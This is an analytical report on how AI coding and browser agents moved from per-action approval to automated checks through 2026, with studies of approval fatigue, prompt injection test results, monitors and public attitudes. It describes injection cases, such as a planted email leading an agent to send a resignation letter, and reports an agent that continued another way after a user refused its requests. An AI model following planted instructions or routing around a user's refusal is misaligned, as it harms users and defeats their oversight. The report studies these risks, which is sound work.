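| December 17, 2024 | Cursor | Introduces Yolo Mode |
| July 2025 | Cursor | Replaces its list of forbidden commands with a list of permitted ones |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Code | Introduces auto mode as an option |
| May 22, 2026 | Cursor | Closes "Ask Every Time" to new users |
| May 29, 2026 | Cursor | Makes Auto-review the recommended default |
| August 14, 2026 | Claude Code | Makes auto mode the default on Pro, Max and Team plans |
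| August 20, 2026 | Codex | Removes the "untrusted" approval policy |
| Late October 2026 | Most Claude apps | Make auto mode the default on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By November 2026 | Claude Code | Starts interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan in recent versions |

Some of the changes made the agents more restricted. AlternativeTo's *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls* reports that in July 2025 Cursor replaced its list of forbidden commands with a list of permitted ones, which also blocks dangerous commands that nobody thought to forbid. OpenAI also tightened the Codex sandbox at about the time it removed "untrusted". Vaughan reports that on Linux and Windows, the sandbox had silently allowed access to files when it couldn't determine whether its rules permitted it, and that a new version blocked access in those cases. This is why he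 calls the changes a "hardening", even though removing "untrusted" took away a human checkpoint.

### What the agents could do without asking by late 2026

The three products had all moved away from constant approval, but their defaults still differed.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting setting | Auto mode | Ask for approval | Auto-review, as the recommended default |
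| What runs without review | Reading files, and most edits in the working folder | Edits and routine commands inside the sandbox | Commands the user has listed, and commands that can run in the sandbox |
| Who reviews most other actions | A model | The user | A model |
| Internet access for commands | Requests that only fetch information normally go ahead | Off until the user approves it | Limited in the sandbox to a list of common programming sites |

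The Codex default relies most on the sandbox. OpenAI recommends letting the agent edit files only in folders under version control, where a program records changes so the user can usually undo them. For other folders, it recommends read-only access.

OpenAI also offers automatic review, but users have to enable it first. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions page, says that "Ask for approval" is always available in the ChatGPT desktop app, while automatic review and full access appear in the menu only after the user enables them in the settings. The user must then select one from the menu to use it. The app displays a warning that full access "significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks, or unexpected behavior".

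These limits protect only users who understand them. In the forum post *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, a Cursor user said they hadn't realised that the agent had shell access to all the files on their computer. They had opened its top-level folder as the workspace, so the sandbox included almost everything they might have wanted to protect. They had also assumed that the "Command Allowlist" would block unlisted commands, but these still ran inside the workspace. Someone looking at this user's settings might have concluded that they trusted the agent with the whole machine.

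By default, Cursor's agent could also read files outside the workspace without asking. On October 1, 2026, Cursor added a setting that requires approval for this, but it was off unless the user or their employer turned it on.

### Did the companies follow their users?

People tend to keep whatever option they start with. *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), by the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Of these employees, 86% were in the plan, compared with 49% of similar employees hired earlier, who had to sign up. Changing a default takes effort, and people may also read the default as a recommendation from someone who knows more than they do.

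Permission settings differ from savings plans because a strict setting keeps prompting users, and each prompt reminds them that the setting exists and gives them a reason to loosen it. Users with a permissive setting get no reminder to tighten it until something goes wrong. The statistics fit this pattern, since about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that allowed more, while almost none of the files in UpGuard's sample contained a rule that forbade anything. Over time, users will therefore probably loosen a strict default and keep a permissive one.

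The order of events supports the view that the companies followed their users. UpGuard found broad permissions in January 2026, before any of that year's changes to the defaults, and Anthropic's June figures came before its August announcement. One of Anthropic's customers, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. The new default could be stricter for users who had removed their checks, because auto mode suspends rules that allow actions as broad as running "any Python program".

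But many users had not loosened their settings this far. In June, three-quarters of interactive sessions did not start in bypass mode, and 38% of users had neither used that mode nor clicked "don't ask again". The August change also applied to people who had never chosen a mode. Anthropic can reasonably claim to have followed the users who were already avoiding prompts, but it also loosened the default for users who had not done so themselves.

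The companies had also helped create the behaviour they were responding to. According to UpGuard, Claude Code offers to save a rule when a user keeps approving similar actions, and the rule may allow a command with any options. Many of the permissions in UpGuard's sample may therefore have started as Claude Code's suggestions. Anthropic later added a "Yes, and switch to auto mode" option to the prompts for shell commands.

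Cursor went further by letting the approval of one command change the mode for all of the agent's work. In the forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a user complained that this happened through an already ticked "Enable Auto-review" box on an approval prompt. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, confirmed this and agreed that it "isn't clear enough on consent", but added that Auto-review still checks risky commands. Even so, a user who changed modes this way had agreed to only one command, while Cursor's logs would record them as choosing greater autonomy for the agent.

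Anthropic also had a commercial reason to encourage the change, because it hoped to sell higher productivity. It says auto mode makes it more practical to leave its newer models working for hours, and that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes, though those customers may have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic also stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max and Team plans for the extra computing that auto mode's checks require.

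The removal of strict options is harder to explain as a response to demand. Even if most people disliked "Ask Every Time", Cursor could have changed the default and kept the mode for those who wanted it. Cursor and OpenAI may have wanted fewer settings to maintain, and both left ways to recreate some of the old behaviour. But anyone who wanted close supervision now had to combine other settings to get it.

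The evidence suggests that users first chose looser permissions, and companies then made them the default for many people who had not chosen them. Anthropic could test how much of the later growth in auto mode came from the default, because it switched different groups of customers at different times. If people wanted auto mode anyway, its use should have grown at a similar rate on Enterprise plans while it was still optional there. If the default caused most of the growth, use should have jumped in each group when that group's default changed, with few people switching back to Manual mode. The usage figures in Anthropic's announcement predate the August switch, so they can't show how much the default mattered.

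## Do people read the actions they approve?

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it argued that many users were clicking through permission prompts without reviewing them. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but independent studies also find that people approve many actions they should refuse. The number depends a lot on the information in the prompt.

### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't settle the question

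In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier that year. Anthropic didn't explain the rise. The agent may have been proposing better actions, or users may have been paying less attention.

A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 10 of the requests are dangerous. A reviewer who reads every request and makes no mistakes blocks those 10 and approves 99% of the total, only one percentage point less than someone who approves everything without reading.

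Anthropic's automated check approves an even larger share of actions than users do. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. Irreversible actions were also rare in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which an AI model classified just 0.8% of nearly a million actions as irreversible. Those actions came from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

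Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users look at plans more closely. That may be true, but users also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may prefer a different design, for example, whereas they seldom have a reason to refuse a command that runs the tests. The gap could therefore exist even if users read plans and individual requests with equal care.

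To find out whether people read prompts, researchers need to include actions they know to be dangerous and see who stops them.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also ran auto mode's check on the same commands.

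The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), and the check blocked it 937 times (89%). Anthropic also reported how many commands only the check or only the tester caught, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

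Requiring both the testers and the check to approve every action would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the check missed, so those commands seem to have been especially hard for people to recognise too.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue could explain this decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

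The 13.6% figure may not apply to ordinary users. Anthropic ran the study to support a product decision, and testers would lose nothing by approving the deletion of someone else's practice files. They may also reasonably have assumed that the study's organisers had thought about safety. A programmer working on their own project might check actions more carefully. On the other hand, people often behave more carefully when they know someone is evaluating them, so the testers may have been more attentive than usual.

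The check may also have caught a larger share of the commands than it would in practice, because they were clearly dangerous. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had authorised, it missed 17%, compared with 11% in the experiment. Anthropic wrote at the time that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". Few of the testers in the experiment reviewed actions that carefully.

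Anthropic has some evidence from people with their own work at stake. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that real users also approve harmful actions. It is weaker evidence that auto mode is safer, because auto mode was still optional and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

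### What the prompt leaves out

Some approvals that look careless may come from people who read the prompt but couldn't tell what the action would do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. One of its examples is a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains.

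An approval prompt can also show an action accurately but omit the earlier steps that make it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so even an attentive user might approve.

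Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to review 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. They divided the volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different kind of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
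| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, although the groups were small and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Prompts with more information also took longer to review. Anthropic says its prompts present developers with "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. At 100 decisions a day, the short prompts would take about 27 minutes and the ones with a full log about 64. People who use agents to save time may not want to spend an hour a day supervising them.

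The volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the short prompts, far more than Anthropic's testers did. This is unsurprising, since reviewing requests was their only job and every second request was unsafe. Hossain and colleagues warn that when unsafe requests are rare, as they would be in normal use, the main danger is that people get used to the prompts.

People without software experience can be quite selective when a prompt describes an everyday action in plain language. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 113 such people supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to allow each action. A second decided only on those that a model didn't allow automatically. The third set rules in advance,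 choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The group that decided on everything blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Most approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight (88%), but few approved a public post saying the user was travelling (21%). Excluding the airport call, which many people might welcome, they approved about a third of the overreaching actions. They were evidently reading at least some of what they approved.

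The group with rules did worse. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. In that group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them with a person's approval. Across all three groups, people approved 371 of the 791 overreaching actions, or 47%, and those approvals accounted for 96% of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

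Fewer prompts didn't make people noticeably more careful. The group with a model's help answered 10 prompts instead of 18 and blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the group that answered all 18. But the sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter, and involved no real money or messages. Yan also found that participants in all three groups felt highly in control, including those with the weakest protection.

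### How people get used to warnings

Security researchers had seen people stop noticing warnings long before AI agents began asking for permission. Psychologists call this habituation, in which people respond less to something as it is repeated, without deciding to ignore it. The blog post *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015) quotes a brain-imaging study in which activity in visual areas of the brain dropped sharply after the second exposure to a warning.

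In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues showed people the same computer message many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In their follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), the share who noticed a change fell to a third when they showed a message more often.

These experiments squeezed many messages into a short time. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) instead followed people for three weeks as they used their own phones. The researchers secretly ran an online app store and asked students to download and rank three apps from it each weekday. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They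 had passed a quiz on these rules and could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

The 102 students who stayed in the study saw 7,248 permission warnings. They rejected 87% of risky apps at the start but only 64% by the end. The rate fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings changed colour, moved or otherwise varied in appearance.

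In a survey at the end of the three weeks, the students still rated their concern about the risky permissions as high, at an average of 6 on a seven-point scale. People can therefore approve more risky actions without deciding that those actions are safe.

Programmers who use agents may get used to prompts faster than these students did. The students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday, while Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Dangerous commands also appear in the same kind of prompt as harmless ones. According to *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), people who get used to ordinary notifications can also ignore security warnings they have never seen before, especially if the two look alike. Anthropic's testers may have already had years of practice dismissing pop-ups, which could help explain why they missed so much even early in a session.

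Falling attention could come from trust rather than habituation. Someone who has approved 500 harmless commands has learned that the next one will probably be harmless, and may reasonably spend less time on it. Behavior after a break could help distinguish the two. Vance and colleagues found that the students became somewhat more careful again after a day without warnings, but a programmer who has simply learned to trust an agent should be no more careful on Monday morning than on Friday afternoon. Anthropic could check this in its logs, though it would have to account for people doing different work at different times.

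### What programmers say about their own habits

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. While 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

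One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar, and "after that, I stopped caring", they said. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third found it exhausting to read the requests carefully but became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

Most respondents still had limits. About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% said the same about email and other personal information, and 56% would never grant administrator rights. In addition, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This could be a sensible way to handle hundreds of prompts, provided they notice the dangerous ones.

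These answers come from volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people may overestimate how carefully they read and how firm their limits are. Before the simulated day in Yan's experiment, some participants said they would never want an assistant to take a certain action, but later set a rule that let it ask. When it asked, they approved the action in 24 of 56 cases. Almost half of the people in the group with rules did this at least once.

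Users who keep a limit only in their heads have to read each prompt to enforce it. A deny rule works even when nobody is paying attention, but hardly any of the settings files that UpGuard collected contained one. Refusing a request may not enforce the limit either. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected those refusals.

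### Less care or a different kind of supervision?

Experienced users often let the agent work without approving individual actions. Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, covered Claude Code users who had signed up since September 19, 2025. New users let the agent work without manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

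Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary, and weren't necessarily giving up oversight.

Following an agent's overall approach is a reasonable way to supervise it, because someone who understands the project may learn more from that than from reading every command. Salerno and colleagues' respondents described something similar, with 69% saying they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents mid-task and 52% saying they checked the result at the end. But 40% also said they sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring.

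The rise in interruptions could have simpler causes. A user who approves each action can correct the agent at the next prompt, but a user who has turned prompts off has to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Reaching 750 sessions in the five months between September 19 and the study's publication would have taken about five sessions a day, and people that enthusiastic about the tool may have trusted it more from the start.

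The reasons people gave for interrupting, as classified by an AI model, were more about getting the work done than preventing harm. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have stopped something dangerous, but none of the other common reasons in Anthropic's list, such as changing the requirements or wanting to do the next step oneself, suggests that the user had spotted a threat.

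The longest turns also grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth, whereas it would have jumped with each new model if better models were the only cause. It suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January, as the number of users doubled, so changes in who was using Claude Code may also have mattered. A long turn shows that nobody stopped the agent, but not whether the user was watching it.

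To show that experienced users supervise differently but equally well, researchers would need to know whether those users catch as many mistakes. The closest evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), a study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't detect. Participants had instructions explaining that the tests covered only basic functionality, but they found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that their solution was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

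Participants who often delegated long tasks to AI were no more thorough or successful than those who rarely did. Programming skill seemed to matter, though the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Participants also did better right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, fixing half of the hidden defects, but they fixed only one of 11 if they had completed one trouble-free task in between. These numbers are also small, but they suggest that seeing an agent fail may not keep people alert for long.

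The study tested how well people check finished code, so it can't show how often they would interrupt a dangerous action. Still, it gives little reason to assume that people supervise agents better just because they use them more. Watching and interrupting can work well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, because the user has time to notice and can usually undo the work easily. It protects much less against a command that deletes a database or publishes a password within a second. For actions like these, turning off approval prompts reduces supervision unless a sandbox or an automated check replaces them.

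## Did browser agents become trusted?

Browser agents are harder to sandbox than coding agents, because people mostly want them to act on real accounts. In 2025, the companies making them relied on small trials, confirmations and lists of forbidden tasks. By late 2026, the companies had opened their agents to far more people and dropped some of the limits. It is less clear that users trusted the agents more.

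### What a logged-in browser adds

After someone logs in to a website, their browser stores a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies them to that site. An agent working in the same browser can therefore use the account without knowing the password. Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading the user's data on another. An agent that works across tabs gets around this separation because it can read a stranger's text in one tab and act on the user's account in another.

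OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a prompt injection found by the company's own automated attacker. The attacker planted an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the letter. OpenAI used this demonstration to strengthen the agent's defences.

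The attack needed both a stranger's text and the user's identity. OpenAI's Atlas browser had a logged-out mode that kept the agent from using that identity, and OpenAI recommended it for any task that didn't need an account. In that mode, the agent could do tasks such as comparing flight prices, but it couldn't answer the user's email.

### The limits at launch

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. It worked in its own remote browser and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), asked the user to take over when a site needed a password or payment details. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page.

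Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, an extension that works in the user's own browser, followed in August 2025. Anthropic wanted testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. In October, OpenAI released Atlas, a complete browser with ChatGPT built in. Anyone with a Mac could use the browser, but its agent mode was limited to some paying customers. Agent mode displayed a warning that attackers might get past the safeguards and "take actions as you on logged in sites", according to Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025).

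| Agent | First release | Asked the user before | Refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Preview for Pro subscribers in the US | Submitting orders, sending email and other significant actions | Banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as one on a job application |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Pilot with 1,000 Max subscribers | Publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data | Financial, adult and pirated-content sites |
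| Atlas agent mode, October 2025 | Preview for Plus, Pro and Business customers | Completing purchases and sending email | Running code in the browser, downloading files and installing extensions |

Perplexity, an AI search company, made a browser called Comet. Fortune (2025) reports that Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed a flaw in Comet and later warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to prompt injection. Brave had a commercial interest in criticising its rivals, but OpenAI and Anthropic said much the same about their own products.

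OpenAI also measured how often Operator went wrong when nobody was attacking it. A version without safeguards made 13 errors on 100 typical tasks, according to the *Operator System Card* (2025). The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations and other safeguards reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, and OpenAI (2025) reported 94% for a new version that May. The 92% and 94% figures measure how often the agent asks, and the user still has to notice the mistake.

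### How the limits changed

Anthropic extended its pilot to all Max subscribers in November 2025 and later to every paid plan. In 2026, it made the extension, by then called Claude in Chrome, generally available. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says that the agent no longer needs approval for every action, because it uses the same automated check as Claude Code's auto mode. Working autonomously was an experimental option in the pilot, but automatic approval is now the default in the version of the side panel that runs on Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

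Claude can now open financial sites if the user gives permission. Other rules became stricter, at least as written. The pilot version could make purchases after asking, but Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions Claude may not take in any mode, including making purchases, creating accounts, and permanently deleting emails.

In the older side panel, Claude first presented a plan that listed the websites it would use. In the Cowork panel, Claude skips the plan and asks people who still want to approve actions themselves about each one. That could make supervision worse, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual requests.

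Anthropic's advice to users has changed much less than the product. The 2025 pilot announcement recommended avoiding sites with financial, legal or medical information, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still does. It also strongly advises against using the extension for "work accounts with sensitive company data". The general availability announcement promotes the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals, using the customer's existing logins. Some dashboards contain nothing sensitive, but an employee who followed the safety advice would have to avoid many of the promoted tasks.

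OpenAI shut down Atlas on August 9, 2026, less than a year after launching it. The shutdown does not necessarily show a loss of confidence in browser agents. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, calls it a reshuffle. OpenAI moved the agent into its ChatGPT desktop app, whose built-in browser can download files, which Atlas's agent could not do.

OpenAI also offers a cloud browser that, like Operator, runs on OpenAI's computers. It keeps working after the user closes their laptop, and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* doesn't mention anything like the old watch mode. The browser stops for confirmation before payments, bookings and other actions that are hard to reverse. By default, it also asks before visiting each new website. Users can instead let ChatGPT judge the address or allow every site, though OpenAI doesn't recommend allowing every site.

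OpenAI's Chrome extension for Codex handles tasks that need the user's existing logins. It also asks before using each new site, and OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* labels the option to stop asking "Elevated Risk". OpenAI has not loosened every restriction, since access to browsing history has no "always allow" option.

### What the published attack rates measure

Both companies published the share of prompt injection attacks that succeeded in their own tests. The 2025 figures describe products that have since changed.

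| Date | Agent | Test | Before the safeguards | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | 31 scenarios | 62% | 23% |
| May 2025 | Operator with a newer model | The same test | Not reported | 20% |
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 | An automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Not reported | About 1% |
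| 2026 | Opus 4.5 with November 2025 safeguards | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026 | Claude in Chrome with Opus 5 | The same stronger attacks | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026 | Claude in Chrome with Fable 5 | The same stronger attacks | Not reported | 0.3% |

Every test case was an attack, so none of these percentages measures an ordinary user's chance of suffering one. OpenAI chose Operator's 31 scenarios because they had fooled earlier versions, and the drop from 23% to 20% amounts to about one scenario. Operator also had a separate monitor that paused the agent when it detected a suspicious screen. The monitor caught all but one of 77 attempted attacks and raised false alarms on about one in 300 ordinary screens. When new attacks exposed gaps in the monitor during one testing session, OpenAI raised its detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day, but a real attacker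 might have found the gaps first.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* that about 1% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, and said this rate "still represents meaningful risk". When it later tried stronger attacks on the same model with the best safeguards from that month, 16.7% succeeded. The model's settings also differed between the tests, so the stronger attacks may not explain the whole increase. Still, the first test probably made the extension look much safer than it would have been against a skilled attacker.

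The latest results could become outdated in the same way. Anthropic retired its original test because none of its attacks still worked against the newest models. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks the replacement contains, though a rate of 0.3% implies at least a few hundred. Even if 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could plausibly be as high as 1%.

Results also depend on who is attacking and how often they can try. In OpenAI's tests on an older model, the automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of a model operating a computer, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A website owner who can show an agent a different page on every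 visit might get many attempts.

The improvement on Anthropic's newer test is still large. The success rate for attacks from the same collection fell from 16.7% to between 0% and 0.3%. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. OpenAI's latest figures are harder to apply to browsers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.6 model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in chat. The rates were higher when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they reach a browser agent.

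### Bans, warnings and blocked agents

Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, warned companies to ban AI browsers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*. It is unclear how many did so, or whether Gartner later relaxed its advice. The products have changed so much that an old ban may no longer cover them. A company that blocked Atlas in 2025 now has to decide separately about a desktop app, a Chrome extension and a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers.

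Claude in Chrome is off by default in organisations that have enabled Anthropic's HIPAA settings. Even after an administrator turns it on, it can't open any website until the administrator allows specific sites or changes the general policy. Other business customers can restrict the agent to approved sites, which reduces the risk without banning it completely.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly urged organisations to reduce both the likelihood of prompt injection and the damage a successful attack could do, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. AI companies have followed the first part more consistently than the second. Better training and automated checks make attacks less likely to succeed, but letting agents download files or open financial sites increases the potential damage. The cloud browser's separate logins limit that damage, because an attacker can reach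 only the accounts the user has signed in to there.

Website owners can also block agents. OpenAI acknowledges that some sites block its cloud browser and says they are free to decide, but it also works with site operators to expand access and publishes instructions for letting the agent in. Sites probably find it harder to block an extension in a user's own browser, because it uses that person's normal connection and login. Anthropic bars Claude from bypassing CAPTCHAs and makes the user responsible for following each site's rules on automated access.

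### Are layered safeguards enough?

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared the problem to online scams, which people manage without eliminating. It argued that several imperfect defences can make attacks difficult and expensive. A hidden instruction would work only if the model followed it, the monitor missed it and, for an important action, the user confirmed the action. Anthropic makes a similar argument and says its defences gave it the confidence to make its browser extension generally available.

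The Decoder calls the comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading. Scams exploit people's inattention or trust, and training can help people resist them, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in the model. On this view, OpenAI is shifting responsibility for a flaw it should fix itself.

Willison (2025) called the 11.2% rate in Anthropic's pilot "a catastrophic failure rate". Rates have fallen a long way since then, but he also doubted that releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection, which no company claims to have.

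The Decoder is right about the cause, but people can reasonably use a technology with a flaw that can't be fixed if the remaining harm is rare and limited. People still use email after decades of phishing. Agents call for more caution than email for two reasons. An attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others, whereas a scam has to fool each person separately. The user also bears much of the loss, since Anthropic says users remain responsible for the messages Claude sends and the data it accesses.

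The argument for layered safeguards is strongest when the agent can't do much damage. Someone who asks a logged-out agent to compare hotels has little to lose if an attack succeeds. But if a lawyer gives an agent access to an inbox containing confidential documents, one successful attack could do irreversible harm, so even a 0.3% failure rate may be too high.

### Has use grown, or trust?

Far more people can use browser agents now than could in 2025. Anthropic's extension went from 1,000 invited testers to every paying subscriber in about a year, so its use has almost certainly grown. But figures on how many people use browser agents are scarce. Particle.news' *OpenAI Brings Codex Into Chrome With New Extension* reports about 4 million weekly users in 2026, an eightfold rise, but that number appears to cover all of Codex, and many of those users may only write code with it.

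The companies act as though they trust their agents more. Anthropic lets an automated check approve actions that users once approved themselves, and OpenAI lets its cloud browser continue after the user has left. Better test results support these decisions, though both companies also have a financial interest in selling subscriptions.

Users may accept an agent without feeling comfortable with it. In *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension*, a TechRadar reviewer let Claude work unsupervised across many tabs, even when it submitted passwords. The reviewer still worried about having shared too much and not knowing which accounts Claude had logged in to. This is one person's experience, but it fits Fox-Glassman and Weber's formula, in which a large enough benefit makes people willing to accept a risk that still worries them.

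The evidence supports growth in access to browser agents and probably in their use, but it doesn't establish that users trust them more. The choices people make after trying one would be more informative. Claude's side panel saves a user's switch from automatic to manual approval, so Anthropic could count how many people switch and how many switch back. It could also compare how often people give the agent access to their bank accounts in their first and sixth months of use.

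## Will the public let agents spend money?

Programmers gave their agents more freedom during 2025 and 2026. The wider public also used AI more in those years but became more negative about it. In most surveys, people said they wanted to keep control of payments. Money is a good test of how far ordinary people will trust an agent, because nearly everyone has some and understands what losing it would mean.

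### Opinions about AI in general

Since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans whether AI does more harm than good. The share who said it does more harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The fall came at about the same time as programmers were getting comfortable with AI. The rise from 2025 to 2026 was steepest among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%.

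*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February, found that 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. Seventy-one percent thought AI would make their personal information less secure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

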